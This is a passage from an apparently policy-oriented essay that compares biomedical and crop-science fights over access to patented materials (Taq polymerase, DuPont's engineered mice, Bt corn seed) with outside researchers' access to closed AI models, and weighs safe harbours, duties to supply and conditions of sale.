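Roche removed much of that protection by tracking down names and giving them to a court. A telephone survey cited by Eisenberg fits the same pattern. Of 132 directors of American genetic-testing laboratories, 65% had heard from a patent holder about possible infringement and 25% had stopped offering a test because of a patent or licence. Among the laboratories contacted by patent holders, 71% of those at companies had been unable to perform a test, against 24% of those at universities. These laboratories provide a medical service and may compete with the patent's owner, so they are more attractive targets than scientists doing basic research.

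| The threat | Who faced it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| News of the *Madey* ruling | Academic biomedical researchers | About 2% began checking for patents |
| A general warning from their institution | Academic biomedical researchers | 5.9% checked regularly, against 4.5% without a warning |
| Colleagues' names on a list in court | American academics who used Taq | Their papers shifted towards Roche's enzyme |
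| Direct contact from patent holders, common in this field | Genetic-testing laboratories | 25% stopped offering a test |

Specific threats do not always stop research. Interviews from the early 2000s found that universities typically answered infringement notices by saying that their research was not commercial and would continue. When DuPont demanded licences for its cancer-prone mice, some scientists ignored the patent and bred their own. They probably had less to fear because they had many allies and no cheap alternative. Scientists who used Promega's Taq, by contrast, could avoid the problem by ordering from a different supplier.

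### Which case AI researchers resemble

An AI developer can see every prompt that a researcher sends to its servers. It can search those prompts automatically and close an account without going to court. A patent owner has neither advantage. The size of the penalty matters less than it might seem, because a researcher who weighs up a risk also has to consider how likely the penalty is. A rough measure of the deterrent is

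$$D = p \times q \times L$$

where $p$ is the chance that the owner notices, $q$ the chance that it then acts, and $L$ what the researcher would lose. With invented numbers, a patent suit that would cost $1 million, with a 1% chance of discovery and a 1% chance that the owner then sues, has an expected cost of $100, and the university would probably pay most of it. An account ban that wastes $4,000 of work, with a 50% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a ban, also has an expected cost of $100. The ban deters as much as a lawsuit 250 times as expensive, and its cost falls on the researcher.

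A ban can also end a study halfway through, whereas a patent suit usually comes after the experiment is over. Researchers who go unnoticed while prompting a model reveal themselves when they publish, because a paper about a model's flaws normally names the model. A developer could compile a list of names from published papers, as Roche did.

Still, most AI researchers are not yet in the position of the 200 scientists on Roche's list. No developer is known to have published such a list, and only a few cases of warnings or bans are public. A busy service handles so many prompts that its filters may not distinguish a careful researcher from an ordinary user. Developers also have a reason to be tolerant, because outsiders find flaws that developers can fix. For most researchers the threat is probably still vague, and the patent surveys suggest that they will mostly ignore it. But a developer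 could threaten a particular researcher with a single automated email, which would take far less effort than Roche's list did. The users who received warnings in 2024 for probing the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models were much closer to the position of the scientists Roche listed.

If developers started threatening researchers individually, the damage could be greater than in biology. A geneticist who changed suppliers still had Taq, but a safety researcher who moves from a closed model to an open-weight one is studying a different model, and the closed model loses a tester. The shift to Llama 2 that Longpre and colleagues described would be such a loss if fear caused it.

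The PCR case also suggests that a promise not to sue may not be enough. The academics changed their behaviour even though Roche had said it would leave them alone and most of them believed the law protected them. A statute might reassure people more than a company's statement or a legal tradition they only partly remember. But immunity from lawsuits does little for researchers who expect to lose an account and don't expect to be sued. On this evidence, protection against bans is the more valuable part of a safe harbour, and HackerOne's standard statement leaves it out.

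### Measuring the fear directly

A survey like that of Walsh and colleagues would be a good start. It should ask AI researchers about the last test of a closed model that they considered and dropped, and let them choose among reasons such as cost, time, lack of access, the terms of service and fear of a ban. It should also record whether a developer had ever contacted them, so that vague and specific threats can be told apart. To estimate a rate of around 5% to within two percentage points, the survey would need about

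$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} \approx 456$$

replies, or about 1,140 invitations if 40% answered. The sample should include artists, journalists and independent testers, who may have more to fear than professors and would not appear in a list of university staff.

Researchers could check what people say against published papers, as they did for Taq. They could count independent safety papers on a company's models before and after it promised not to ban testers, and compare the change with that for similar models from companies that made no such promise. If papers on the first company's models rose from 40 to 60 a year while papers on the others rose from 40 to 50, the promise might account for about 10 of the extra 20. A new release could produce the same rise, so the comparison would need several companies and several dates.

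The most convincing test would be a randomised trial. A developer could let an outside body recruit 400 researchers who wanted to run tests that the developer's usage policy forbids. A random half would get the developer's written guarantee that it would not close their accounts. If many more of the researchers with the guarantee completed their tests, fear of a ban was stopping research. If both groups completed about the same number, a safe harbour would probably add little for people like them. The outside body would have to keep the names from the developer until the trial ended, because otherwise signing up would put researchers on the kind of list the biologists feared.

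## Whether protection from lawsuits is enough when the owner holds the material

Biologists who feared a lawsuit from Roche could still get Taq, because two companies sold it. But much of what biologists need is not for sale. A mouse with one particular gene removed, or a line of cells grown from one tumour, may exist only in the laboratory that made it. A scientist who wants it has to ask that laboratory, and a promise not to sue would not oblige the laboratory to provide it.

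### Why a mouse is easier to withhold than a method

Cohen and Walsh distinguish *legal* excludability, the right to stop others from using something, from *practical* excludability, the ability to stop them cheaply. As the previous section showed, a patent gives its owner the right but often not the ability, because scientists can follow the published description without the owner noticing.

Anyone who wants a mouse from the only breeding pair has to ask the holder, who can refuse by ignoring the letter. Ignoring it takes no effort, whereas agreeing means breeding extra animals and paying to ship them. The owner's inertia, which protects people who infringe a patent, therefore works against people who ask for a mouse.

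Infringement can even benefit a patent's owner. Human Genome Sciences, a biotechnology company, held a patent on a receptor in human cells. Government scientists using the receptor without a licence discovered its connection to HIV infection. According to Cohen and Walsh, the company was pleased because the discovery made its patent much more valuable, and it offered to provide research tools for further work. But a holder who shares a material can lose a discovery to someone else. Galileo limited access to his telescope so that he would get the credit for the next discoveries made with it.

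Patents have more effect on genetic-testing laboratories. In the telephone survey described earlier, laboratories that had given up tests often mentioned the patents of Myriad Genetics, a testing company. In another survey that Cohen and Walsh cite, 30% of clinical laboratories had dropped or never developed a test for the gene behind haemochromatosis, an iron disorder, after someone patented it.

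The same distinction limits what a compulsory patent licence can achieve. Switzerland lets scientists do research with a patented invention if they compensate the owner. A scientist who already had a patented mouse could then use it legally, but a licence alone would be of little use to one who still needed to obtain the mouse.

Scientists could sometimes make the material themselves. *Where excludability matters* reports how they rated their reasons for not doing so, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Time and cost scored 4.3, lack of equipment or expertise 3.1, and patents 1.6. Drugs were the exception, with patents scoring 3.2. So for most materials, a stronger research exemption would have removed the least important of the three obstacles.

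### What happened when scientists asked

These answers come from the 2004 survey in which about 1% of academic biomedical researchers reported a delay of more than a month because of a patent. About 75% had asked another laboratory for a material in the previous two years, while only 6% had sought permission to use someone's patent. On average they had asked other academics for materials seven times and companies twice.

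The researchers did not receive what they wanted in 19% of their most recent requests. At least 8% had a project delayed because they could not get materials in time. The 8% figure is probably too low, because it counts only people who stopped work for more than a month while negotiating terms and leaves out those who never got a reply.

Refusals also led researchers to abandon projects, whereas nobody in the sample had abandoned one because of a patent. Over two years, the researchers abandoned an average of 0.22 projects each because another academic had not supplied something, or about one project a year for every nine researchers. They abandoned another 0.27 each because of refusals by companies, although they asked companies much less often. Some researchers may have abandoned several projects, so the share affected could be lower than one in nine. Researchers may also have blamed refusals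 for ending projects that were already going badly, but they could have blamed patents in the same way and did not.

Scientists in the survey said they had refused 6% of requests from other academics, but that other academics had refused 18% of the requests they made themselves. Some may not count a request they never answered as a refusal. The true rate could lie anywhere between the two figures, but even 6% is higher than the failure rate the survey found for patents.

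The problem may have been growing. Cohen and Walsh compare the 18% with an earlier survey of genetics researchers, who reported that other academics had denied about 10% of their requests between 1997 and 1999. In that survey, 28% of geneticists reported difficulty repeating published results, and 24% reported significant delays to their own publications. Repeating a published result is often the only way to find out that it was wrong, so withholding a material can keep errors from being found as well as preserve the holder's lead over other researchers.

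Companies refused more often than universities and wanted more in return. When they agreed, they usually sent a *material transfer agreement*, a contract that sets out what the recipient may do.

| | University suppliers | Company suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests not met | 18% | 33% |
| Asked the recipient to sign an agreement | 35% | 70% |
| Agreements that claimed rights in later inventions | 29% | 63% |
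| Agreements that asked for royalties | 12% | 32% |
| Agreements that restricted publication | 18% | 58% |
| Negotiations that took over a month | 21% | 35% |

These are the terms suppliers first proposed, and recipients sometimes negotiated better ones. The difference in negotiation length could be due to chance, but the other differences are too large for that to be likely. Academics charged no up-front fee for 93% of the materials they sent, and companies charged none for 85%. More than half of the companies' agreements restricted publication, and OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly fought with their evaluators over the same term.

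Simpler contracts help when both sides want to share, but they don't help a scientist whose request goes unanswered. The National Academies' *Finding the Path* (1999) quotes an official at a research charity who called transfer agreements "a drain in terms of time and administrative funds". Lita Nelson, who ran technology licensing at MIT, said that exchanges between universities were often painless because most used the same one-page form.

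### Who refuses, and why most people don't

*Where excludability matters* also tested which requests failed. Drugs were by far the hardest materials to get. Each additional laboratory competing for the same discovery lowered the odds of receiving a material by about 6%. A patent on the material made no clear difference. Scientists who were asked for materials refused more often if they had more competitors, more requests for each dollar of funding, or a history of commercial activity.

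Cohen and Walsh conclude that academics exclude each other mainly through secrecy and control of materials, and rarely through patents. Scientists withhold materials for commercial reasons, but also to publish first.

Still, scientists met about four-fifths of the requests. Cohen and Walsh suggest that scientists share because they expect to need something in return and because their colleagues would disapprove if they refused. Neither effect was measured directly. If the explanation is right, AI safety researchers should expect less generosity than biologists get. An AI company gains from learning about its model's flaws, but it rarely needs a university's model in exchange, and its executives do not depend on the good opinion of the researchers they turn down.

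A repository can make sharing depend less on goodwill. A scientist deposits a material once, and the repository sends copies to anyone who meets its conditions, so the scientist no longer has to answer each request or decide who receives a copy. Cohen and Walsh cite research by Furman and Stern showing that papers gained significantly more citations after their authors had deposited the materials, especially in later years, when scientists have stopped citing most papers.

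### DuPont's mice

The best evidence on what happens when scientists gain access to a restricted material comes from genetically engineered mice. By the 1990s biologists had several ways to make them. *Knock-out* technology deletes a chosen gene. The *OncoMouse* method inserts a gene that makes the animal prone to cancer. *Cre-lox* lets scientists switch a gene off in one tissue, such as the liver, while leaving it working elsewhere. The University of Utah patented the knock-out method but never enforced the patent against researchers. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on the other two methods. It had developed Cre-lox itself and partly funded the OncoMouse work at Harvard.

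DuPont demanded a licence from anyone who used either kind of mouse. According to the 2009 draft of *Of Mice and Academics* by Murray, Aghion and colleagues, licensed scientists had to report their progress to DuPont every year, limit their informal exchanges of mice, and give the company a share of the revenue from any commercial product that came out of their work. Cohen and Walsh add that DuPont wanted to review publications.

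Very few scientists or institutions signed. AcaWiki's *The Oncomouse that roared*, a summary of another study by Fiona Murray, reports that mouse geneticists loudly denounced the patent and often openly ignored it. In 1992 the director of the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse repository, announced that the laboratory would supply OncoMice without a DuPont licence. Many of the protesters still took out their own patents, which they came to see as suitable to use against companies but not against fellow academics.

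Cre-lox mice were harder to get, because no repository would distribute them. Scientists had to find a colleague who had made the right mouse, and that colleague often wanted co-authorship in return. Both risked a lawsuit, and most universities' official policies forbade the exchange. The alternative was to make a new mouse, which took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patent. Klaus Rajewsky's laboratory in Cologne created an important early mouse of this general kind in 1994 and never thought of patenting it. Jaffe, in *Ongoing Battle Over Transgenic Mice*, reports that Rajewsky expected laboratories around the world to adopt it soon, but it spread more slowly, and he ended up dealing with DuPont.

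Scientists outside DuPont had made and held most of these animals, but DuPont's patents discouraged those scientists from sharing them. A legal threat can do more damage by deterring suppliers than by deterring users, because a geneticist can quietly ignore a patent in her own laboratory, while a repository has to advertise what it supplies.

### The agreements of 1998 and 1999

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, negotiated a settlement for each technology. Its *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) with DuPont's pharmaceutical business covered Cre-lox and took effect on July 1. Harold Varmus, NIH's director, announced it that August. Russo wrote in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* that hundreds of scientists could now use the technology "without looking over their shoulders". DuPont made a separate agreement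 with the Jackson Laboratory, which began to breed and distribute Cre-lox mice.

The OncoMouse settlement took four years to negotiate, according to Fenwick's *Managing Innovation*. NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1999) took effect exactly a year after the first memorandum. It let scientists who worked for NIH or received its grants use the technology in basic research free of charge, as long as the work did not directly benefit a company. In a public statement, *OncoMouse® Agreement*, NIH stressed that DuPont could still earn appropriate value from commercial uses.

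The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains that under the agreements, a scientist at a non-profit institution filled in a one-page form and paid a small fee to cover the cost of the mouse. DuPont no longer received annual reports or had a claim on later discoveries. The agreements did not cover commercial work, so some disputes continued. Jaffe's article describes a "war" over engineered mice that was still going on about ten years after Rajewsky made his.

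### What scientists did with the mice

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used the agreements as a natural experiment. It found that easier access brought in new researchers and more varied research, and did not reduce the creation of new mice. The 2009 draft gives detailed figures, and Aghion's lecture slides from after publication, *Économie de la science* (2016), give the same main estimates.

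Scientists who create a new kind of mouse publish a paper about it, and later users normally cite that paper. Citations therefore give a rough record of who used which mouse and for what. The researchers collected the papers for 2,171 mice published between 1987 and 1998. DuPont's agreements covered 130 of the mice, 28 made with Cre-lox and 102 with the OncoMouse method. The other 2,041 (1,895 knock-out mice and 146 with natural mutations) served as a comparison group because access to them did not change.

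A simple count of citations before and after the agreements would mislead, because papers attract fewer citations as they age and the whole field was growing. The researchers therefore used a method called *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other over the same period. Suppose a typical Cre-lox paper went from 10 citations a year to 12, while a typical knock-out paper of the same age went from 20 to 18.4. The estimated effect of the agreement would be

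$$\frac{12/10}{18.4/20} \approx 1.30$$

or an increase of 30% over what would otherwise have happened. The actual model also adjusts for each paper's usual popularity, its age and the calendar year.

The actual estimate was also 30%. The increase was 22% in the first three years after an initial period allowed for new work to be published, and 43% in later years. Citations in the most prestigious journals rose by 41%.

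Most of the growth came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited a particular mouse before rose by 38%, while those by earlier users rose by 13%, which could be due to chance. Keywords that had never appeared in work on a mouse became 26% more common, while familiar ones did not. The American Economic Association suggests this is because a laboratory that already has the mouse and good results can keep going, but one with an untested idea is unlikely to pay a high price for an experiment that may fail.

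The study relies on citations, which do not prove that someone used the mouse. Scientists may also have been turning to DuPont's mice before the agreements, but the researchers checked and found almost no earlier difference in trend between the two groups. When each group is allowed its own trend, the immediate effect falls to about 15%, and the gap then widens by roughly 5% a year.

Some scientists may have switched from one kind of mouse to another, so the agreements may have redirected research as well as adding to it. But switching could not have produced the result by shrinking the comparison group. The 130 DuPont mice received about 1,700 citations a year, so a 30% rise is around 500. The knock-out mice used for comparison received about 40,000, so losing 500 would have lowered their total by little more than 1%.

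### Legal permission with and without supply

The Jackson Laboratory had been sending out OncoMice for years, so the 1999 OncoMouse agreement mainly removed the legal threat, which makes it rather like a safe harbour. The 1998 Cre-lox agreement removed the threat and also gave scientists a supplier, so it is more like a safe harbour combined with a duty to supply.

| | OncoMouse, 1999 | Cre-lox, 1998 |
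|---|---|---|
| Supply before the agreement | Jackson Laboratory, against DuPont's wishes | Colleagues only, often for co-authorship |
| What the agreement changed | Legal terms | Legal terms and supply |
| All citations | Up 27% | Up 47% |
| Citations in basic research journals | No clear change | Up 120% |
| Citations in applied research journals | Up 57% | No clear change |

Removing the legal threat evidently helped on its own. Scientists who could already get OncoMice had been wary of using them in applied research, where DuPont was more likely to object, and applied research with these mice increased once the threat was gone. This fits the evidence from Taq that a specific threat from a determined owner changes what scientists do. But basic research increased only for the mice that had also been hard to obtain.

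The comparison is only suggestive. With only 28 Cre-lox mice, the 95% confidence interval for their total increase runs from about 17% to 84%. This overlaps with the interval for OncoMice, 13% to 42%, so the two agreements may have had equally large effects overall. The contrast between basic and applied research is sharper, but the two technologies also suit different experiments.

A safe harbour would not give the university team a closed model's activations, so the team is in the position of a geneticist without a Cre-lox mouse. In one respect it is worse off. The geneticist could look for a colleague who had made the mouse and was willing to break the rules by sharing it, but nobody outside the developer has a legitimate copy of a closed model to share.

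### How far weights resemble mice

A closed model, like a rare lab mouse, is expensive to remake, and its owner can refuse a researcher by doing nothing. The owner also bears the burden of granting access. These similarities suggest that Cohen and Walsh's main finding applies to AI, and that control of the weights keeps researchers out more effectively than any legal claim. However, three differences make it risky to copy the remedy.

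The first is how easily people can copy weights. A laboratory needs cages, staff and months of breeding to build up a colony of mice. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in an hour and a half. Every copy is exact, and the recipient can make more. A repository for weights would therefore be much cheaper to run than the Jackson Laboratory, but a leak from it would do far more damage.

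Misuse could also do more harm with an AI model than with OncoMice. If a scientist broke DuPont's rules and gave a friend some OncoMice, DuPont might lose a licence fee. Someone who leaked a model with powerful hacking abilities could give criminals a tool that nobody could switch off, so it would be reckless to distribute such a model with only a one-page form and a small fee.

Supervised study on the developer's own machines reduces both dangers, but it gives researchers less independence than the mouse agreements did. Once a laboratory had received its mice, it could breed more and continue without DuPont. Researchers who work through a developer's interface need the developer's cooperation throughout the project, so a law would have to require the developer to maintain access as well as grant it.

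An independent repository might still make sense for old models. Once open-weight models are more capable than a retired model, leaking it would add little danger, and the developer has less reason to pay to keep it available. The repository could then let researchers repeat earlier tests without the developer's help.

The third difference is bargaining power. NIH negotiated for the laboratories it paid, and it could set rules for scientists who made new tools with its money. In December 1999 it published final guidelines on the terms grant recipients should use when they shared or acquired such tools (NIH 1999). In another rule, NIH told grant applicants that "prolonged exclusive use of the mice" was not in the interests of research or public health, according to The Scientist's *The Skinny on Mouse Collaborations*. Many of the people who held mice would soon need another grant, which gave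 NIH leverage over them.

No public funder has comparable leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic, which pay for their models with money from investors and customers. For the same reason, the finding that scientists kept creating new mice after the agreements is less reassuring here. Many of those scientists worked for publications and grants, and DuPont kept its commercial rights. A company that finances its own models might respond differently if it had to give copies away, although it could still sell its models if researchers only studied them under supervision.

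Governments have other kinds of influence over AI developers. They are large customers, and Washington has put pressure on releases. But Washington has not publicly used its influence to get access for university researchers.

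## Whether voluntary agreements keep research independent: genetically modified seed

NIH could bargain with DuPont on behalf of the biologists it funded, and it later set rules for sharing research tools. *Social and Economic Effects of Genetically Engineered Crops*, a National Academies report, notes that American agricultural research had no similar policy. When crop scientists and seed companies disagreed in 2009 over who could test engineered corn, the scientists complained to a regulator, and the companies responded with voluntary terms. Because farmers were already planting the corn on about half of America's corn land, this is the closest case in biotechnology to the argument over testing AI models that the public already uses.

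### The tag on the bag

Bt corn carries a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that lets it produce a toxin that kills pests such as the corn rootworm. Anyone could buy the seed, but each bag sold in the United States and Canada had a tag with a "Technology/Stewardship Agreement" that required buyers not to use the seed for research. Sappington, Ostlie and colleagues (2010), in *Conducting public-sector research on commercialized transgenic seed*, call this a fundamental change, because public scientists had always been free to buy and test any seed, pesticide or fertiliser on the market.

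The ban dated from the industry's early days. Jerry Caulder, who worked at Monsanto and founded the seed company Mycogen, told the trade magazine Ag Professional that nobody knew then how easily rivals could get around the new plant patents. Companies therefore made their terms as restrictive as they could, he said, but preventing basic research "wasn't the intent". The campaign group GMWatch's *Letting science do its job* (2009) reproduces the articles.

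By 2009 the companies were also saying they had to control how people grew regulated crops. But in *Crop scientists say biotechnology seed companies are thwarting research* (Pollack, 2009), an official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that the government required only measures against insect resistance and that the companies had added the other restrictions themselves.

### Two statements to the EPA

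In February 2009 corn entomologists told the EPA that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions" about these crops. They submitted two statements, one for each of two EPA advisory panels due to meet later that month, so accounts differ on the number of signatories. One statement had 26 signatories from 16 states, and the other had 24 from 17 states and also urged the EPA to make companies lift the ban. The scientists withheld their names because almost all of them needed the companies' cooperation, though several soon spoke publicly. They did not oppose the technology.

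Farmers who planted Bt corn had to set aside part of each field as a *refuge* of ordinary corn. Insects that the Bt toxin can still kill survive there and mate with any resistant ones, which slows the spread of resistance. One panel was considering a request from the seed company Pioneer to cut the refuge for rootworm from 20% to about 2% and mix the ordinary seed into the same bag as the Bt seed.

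Christian Krupke, an entomologist at Purdue University, complained that outsiders had been unable to study the plan. Pioneer replied that it had prepared its data with universities in three states. According to MSU Extension's *Scientific advisory panel makes recommendations on optimum acre-max seed blend refuge*, the panel found "no compelling evidence" for going below 20% and asked for more research. Several members also said access to the plants should be more open. The panel could see that the company's case was weak, but it had little independent research to use instead.

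### How permission changed the research

Ken Ostlie of the University of Minnesota wanted to compare three companies' insect-resistant corn. Most earlier work concerned the western corn rootworm, but Minnesota's farmers had a growing problem with the northern species. The state's corn growers paid for the study, and all three companies agreed to it for 2007. Syngenta withdrew before the 2008 season, and the study stopped.

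Ostlie said the company had decided that continuing was not in its interest. A Syngenta spokesman told Waltz that the company had stopped taking part in any comparisons because its products contained components licensed from other companies, and it had promised those companies not to compare their products (*Under wraps*, *Nature Biotechnology*, reproduced in GMWatch's *New freedom to research GM seeds?*, 2010). This may well be true, and if so, contracts between seed companies could block a study that farmers had paid for.

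Comparisons are fragile because every company has to keep agreeing. Suppose a study of three companies' seed runs for three seasons, and each company has a 90% chance of renewing its permission each time. The chance that the study survives both renewals is

$$0.9^{3 \times 2} \approx 0.53$$

Sappington and colleagues write that many scientists would not start an important experiment without a guarantee that it would not be interrupted, and that universities often would not let them. According to Elson Shields, a Cornell entomologist and the group's spokesman, companies rarely refused in writing, and more often refused verbally or negotiated until the planting date had passed. Holding up permission for a few weeks could therefore delay an experiment by a year.

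Other disputes were about publication. Monsanto wanted the right to approve anything that North Dakota State University and the University of Minnesota published about its new engineered sugar beets. Both universities refused and did no sugar beet research in 2008, the first year farmers could buy the seed. Monsanto said a lawsuit over the beets had made it more careful. The two sides compromised for 2009.

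A more worrying case began in 2001, when Pioneer asked university laboratories to test a corn still in development. An anonymous scientist on the project told Waltz that nearly all the lady beetles that ate the corn died after the eighth day of their life cycle. Pioneer forbade publication, which the contract allowed because the corn was not yet on sale. Two years later Pioneer won approval for a corn with the same toxin. In one of its own studies, Pioneer had fed beetles the purified toxin only until the seventh day.

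Pioneer had two answers to this. A second study followed the beetles through their whole life cycle, on a different diet, and found no harm. The approved corn also carried the new genes at a different place in its genome. The university scientists could have tested these answers by repeating their experiment on the commercial corn, but Pioneer would not give them permission.

The EPA lost advisers as well as data. Sappington and colleagues explain that the agency excluded many of the most experienced entomologists from its advisory panels because of their perceived ties to industry. Those ties were often the agreements the scientists had signed to get seed. An AI regulator with a similar rule might have to exclude METR and Apollo Research, because they too need agreements with the companies they study.

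### What the companies feared

A biotech crop could cost up to $100 million to develop, by the industry's estimate. The companies particularly objected to outsiders breeding from their plants or analysing the engineered genes. They also feared that grain might reach countries that had not approved it, and that they would be liable if a university's trial of an unreleased crop went wrong. Campaigners seized on any negative study, however poor. Eric Sachs of Monsanto said some scientists thought the complaint had been "blown way out of proportion".

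These are reasonable concerns, but most did not require a ban on research. The purchase agreements dealt separately with theft of the technology and with the rules for growing the crops safely. Chris DiFonzo, an entomologist at Michigan State University, pointed out that scientists could buy patented insecticides and test them freely as long as they followed the label. Manufacturers had probably not welcomed some of that work, but the insecticide business had survived.

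Monsanto also had a better record than the complaint implied. By May 2009 it had given blanket permission for research to more than 150 institutions. In a 2013 article in Grist, the journalist Nathanael Johnson asked Shields whether he could have been studying Monsanto's seed all along. "Yes," said Shields. "We just didn't know it." Researchers who knew about the permission were unsure what it covered. DiFonzo could not tell whether "agronomic research" included studying harm to insects other than pests, so she said she would ask for formal permission. The scope of OpenAI's early safe harbour for "academic model safety research" was similarly unclear.

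### The September 2009 principles

In June 2009 the American Seed Trade Association (ASTA) brought scientists and company representatives together in Ames, Iowa. It then drafted principles for research on seed already on sale, and its executive committee approved them in September. The scientists wanted the ban removed from the tag. The companies refused, citing competition, but offered multi-year licences that would override the tag for everyone at a university. Sappington and colleagues reproduce ASTA's principles.

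| Research the principles recommend allowing | Research they do not address |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of yield and of how well products work | Breeding from the plants |
| Composition, such as oil content, and use as animal feed | Working out the genetic make-up of patented traits |
| Effects on pests, including resistance | New ways to detect patented traits |
| Effects on the environment | Changing or improving patented traits |

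ASTA could not make its members adopt the principles. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on conduct that inhibits competition, and ASTA's compliance policy warns that people may infer an illegal agreement from discussions of sensitive topics. Rivals who jointly fixed the terms they offered universities would be taking a legal risk, even though opening products to research sounds good for competition. The principles therefore left each company to set its own terms. The Frontier Model Forum would probably face the same difficulty if it tried to bind AI developers to common rules on access. A statute would avoid this difficulty because the legislature would set the terms.

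The companies soon disagreed about what the principles allowed. To study resistance, entomologists often need to breed a colony of resistant insects, for example to see whether insects that survive one company's toxin also survive another's. Two major companies said informally that the principles allowed this, and two said the principles did not. Because two refused, a scientist could not use such colonies to compare all four companies' products.

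### Whether access improved

In August 2010 Monsanto and the research arm of the US Department of Agriculture finalised a licence that let the department's scientists study the company's commercial seed without asking permission each time. Grist reported that by 2013 Monsanto allowed research at every American university. Shields, who had led the complaint, said access was "working fine" at major agricultural schools that had agreements.

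Scientists elsewhere depended on whether a company chose to negotiate with their university. Shields did not know how companies chose, but thought they might avoid a university that employed a scientist whose work they disliked. ASTA's president, Andrew LaVigne, instead said that smaller companies lacked the lawyers to draft so many agreements. No public evidence shows who was right. Shields also said that scientists still could not study seed before it went on sale, and that a shortage of public money was now a greater obstacle than getting permission.

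The NESS's *Do Seed Companies Restrict Research?* (2013) called this a "mostly happy ending", though it relied heavily on the same interview. Doug Gurian-Sherman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a former EPA biotechnology expert, disagreed. In GMWatch's *GM firms haven't relaxed their control over independent research*, he argued that there was "no real difference" because the companies still decided who got permission. He was right that the companies kept this power, but Shields's account suggests they were using it less.

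Welsh, Glenna and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Property, Scientific Independence, and the Efficacy and Environmental Impacts*, surveyed public- and private-sector entomologists in two regional research groups. They asked whether the ASTA agreement was adequate and whether the scientists had met limits on their own projects. They concluded that limits still existed and were probably depriving the public of some kinds of knowledge about the crops. This is better evidence than one man's experience. But entomologists in a regional group had organised the original complaint, so members of such groups may have been unusually alert to restrictions. The finding that limits remained also doesn't show how far they had eased since 2009.

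The National Academies drew partly on this survey when they reported that university scientists still felt constrained in what they could study and publish. In 2015 researchers needed permission to study a patented crop, and often had to pay a fee. USDA's *More and Better Choices for Farmers* (2023) described complaints that companies were increasingly using licences to override exemptions for research and breeding, and proposed that officials consider adding such an exemption to ordinary patents. Much of that argument concerned plant breeding, which the 2009 principles did not cover, so it is weak evidence that safety testing had become harder again.

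### Seed scientists and invited AI evaluators

AI evaluators who work by invitation have many of the same problems. A developer can decline to renew their access or ask for cuts to a report, and comparing several companies' models requires each company's consent. A university-wide licence would help with some of these problems because it would cover everyone at the university, whether or not the company liked a particular project. The programmes that give free credits to approved AI researchers do not provide such broad access.

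The entomologists could grow the plants from seed themselves, so for most studies they needed only permission. The university team would also need the developer to supply activations. An agreement that only gave permission, as the seed licences did, could therefore fail for AI even if every company honoured it.

Once the lawyers had drafted a licence, another trial also cost a seed company very little, whereas deep access to an AI model takes up engineers' time for as long as the project lasts. Farmers wanted the research because they were paying extra for each engineered trait and needed to know whether it worked, so a seed company that blocked a study risked annoying its customers. By contrast, many of the dangers that AI evaluators study would fall on people who have never bought anything from the developer.

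Seed scientists could also break the rules more easily than AI researchers can. Shields said some bought the seed and did their research anyway, but an AI researcher could not do unauthorized research on a developer's servers unnoticed. However, AI evaluators often see models before release, while the seed principles covered only products already on sale. The lady beetle case suggests that early access is much less useful if the company can suppress the results.

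### Making access a condition of sale

*Do Seed Companies Control GM Crop Research?*, a 2009 Scientific American editorial, proposed a stronger remedy, in which companies would immediately lift the research ban and the EPA would approve new seed for sale only if independent researchers had "unfettered access" to all products on the market. Shields's group was already pressing the EPA for a similar condition.

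This approach is attractive because the regulator controls an approval that the company wants. A company could not drop out of a study after an awkward result without risking that approval, and all its rivals would face the same terms. The approach would also have a fairly good legal basis, because the EPA assesses Bt crops under the pesticide law at issue in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, where the Supreme Court let the government attach known conditions to the right to sell.

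But the condition would apply only to products that the regulator approves. The EPA's authority covers crops that contain pesticides, such as Bt corn, so the condition would not have covered soybeans engineered to survive a weedkiller, which by then made up nearly all of the American soybean crop. Access after approval may also come too late. In Resilience's *Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops* (2010), Bill Freese of the Center for Food Safety, a critic of the industry, said that once regulators had approved a crop, it was almost impossible to get it withdrawn.

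The United States has no general approval process for AI models, so Congress would have to create one or make access a condition of something else developers want, such as government contracts. A condition of sale could require the developer to provide supervised access and let researchers publish. "Unfettered" access would be a mistake for a model with dangerous abilities. The condition should also cover tests before release, or a developer could do what Pioneer did with the beetle results.

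### Testing whether voluntary terms are enough

Shields suggested a good test in 2010. He said he would be optimistic if companies stopped choosing whom to deal with, and if he could publish a paper they disliked without becoming a "bad scientist" in their eyes. Researchers could check this by following scientists after they publish. Suppose companies renewed access for 90% of those with favourable results and 70% of those with unfavourable ones. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, the study would need about

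$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.9\times0.1+0.7\times0.3)}{(0.9-0.7)^2} \approx 59$$

scientists in each group. The researchers would also need to judge the quality of each study, because companies might have good reason to turn away someone whose work was careless.

That test would miss researchers whom companies never gave access. A second study could count how many comparisons of rival seeds universities published before and after they got licences, and measure the change over the same period at universities without licences. If only the universities with licences published more comparisons, the agreements were helping, but voluntary terms were leaving out the other universities.

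AI developers have invited too few evaluators for a similar count. In one encouraging early case, METR called the research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report inadequate and still spent eleven weeks inside the company later that year. To learn whether this is typical, outsiders would need a record of every request for access, including ignored ones, with the developer's reasons and any cuts to the published results. Companies could keep this record voluntarily. If they did not, a legislature could first require it, then use it to decide whether to require access as well.

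## How statutory research rights have worked for software and online platforms

American law gives researchers a kind of safe harbour for breaking some digital locks on software. This exemption has lasted more than ten years but covers little of what AI researchers do. European law is much more ambitious and imposes a duty to supply, under which large online platforms must give data to approved researchers. However, by mid-September 2026 regulators had not approved any applications for the platforms' private data.

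### Breaking the locks on software

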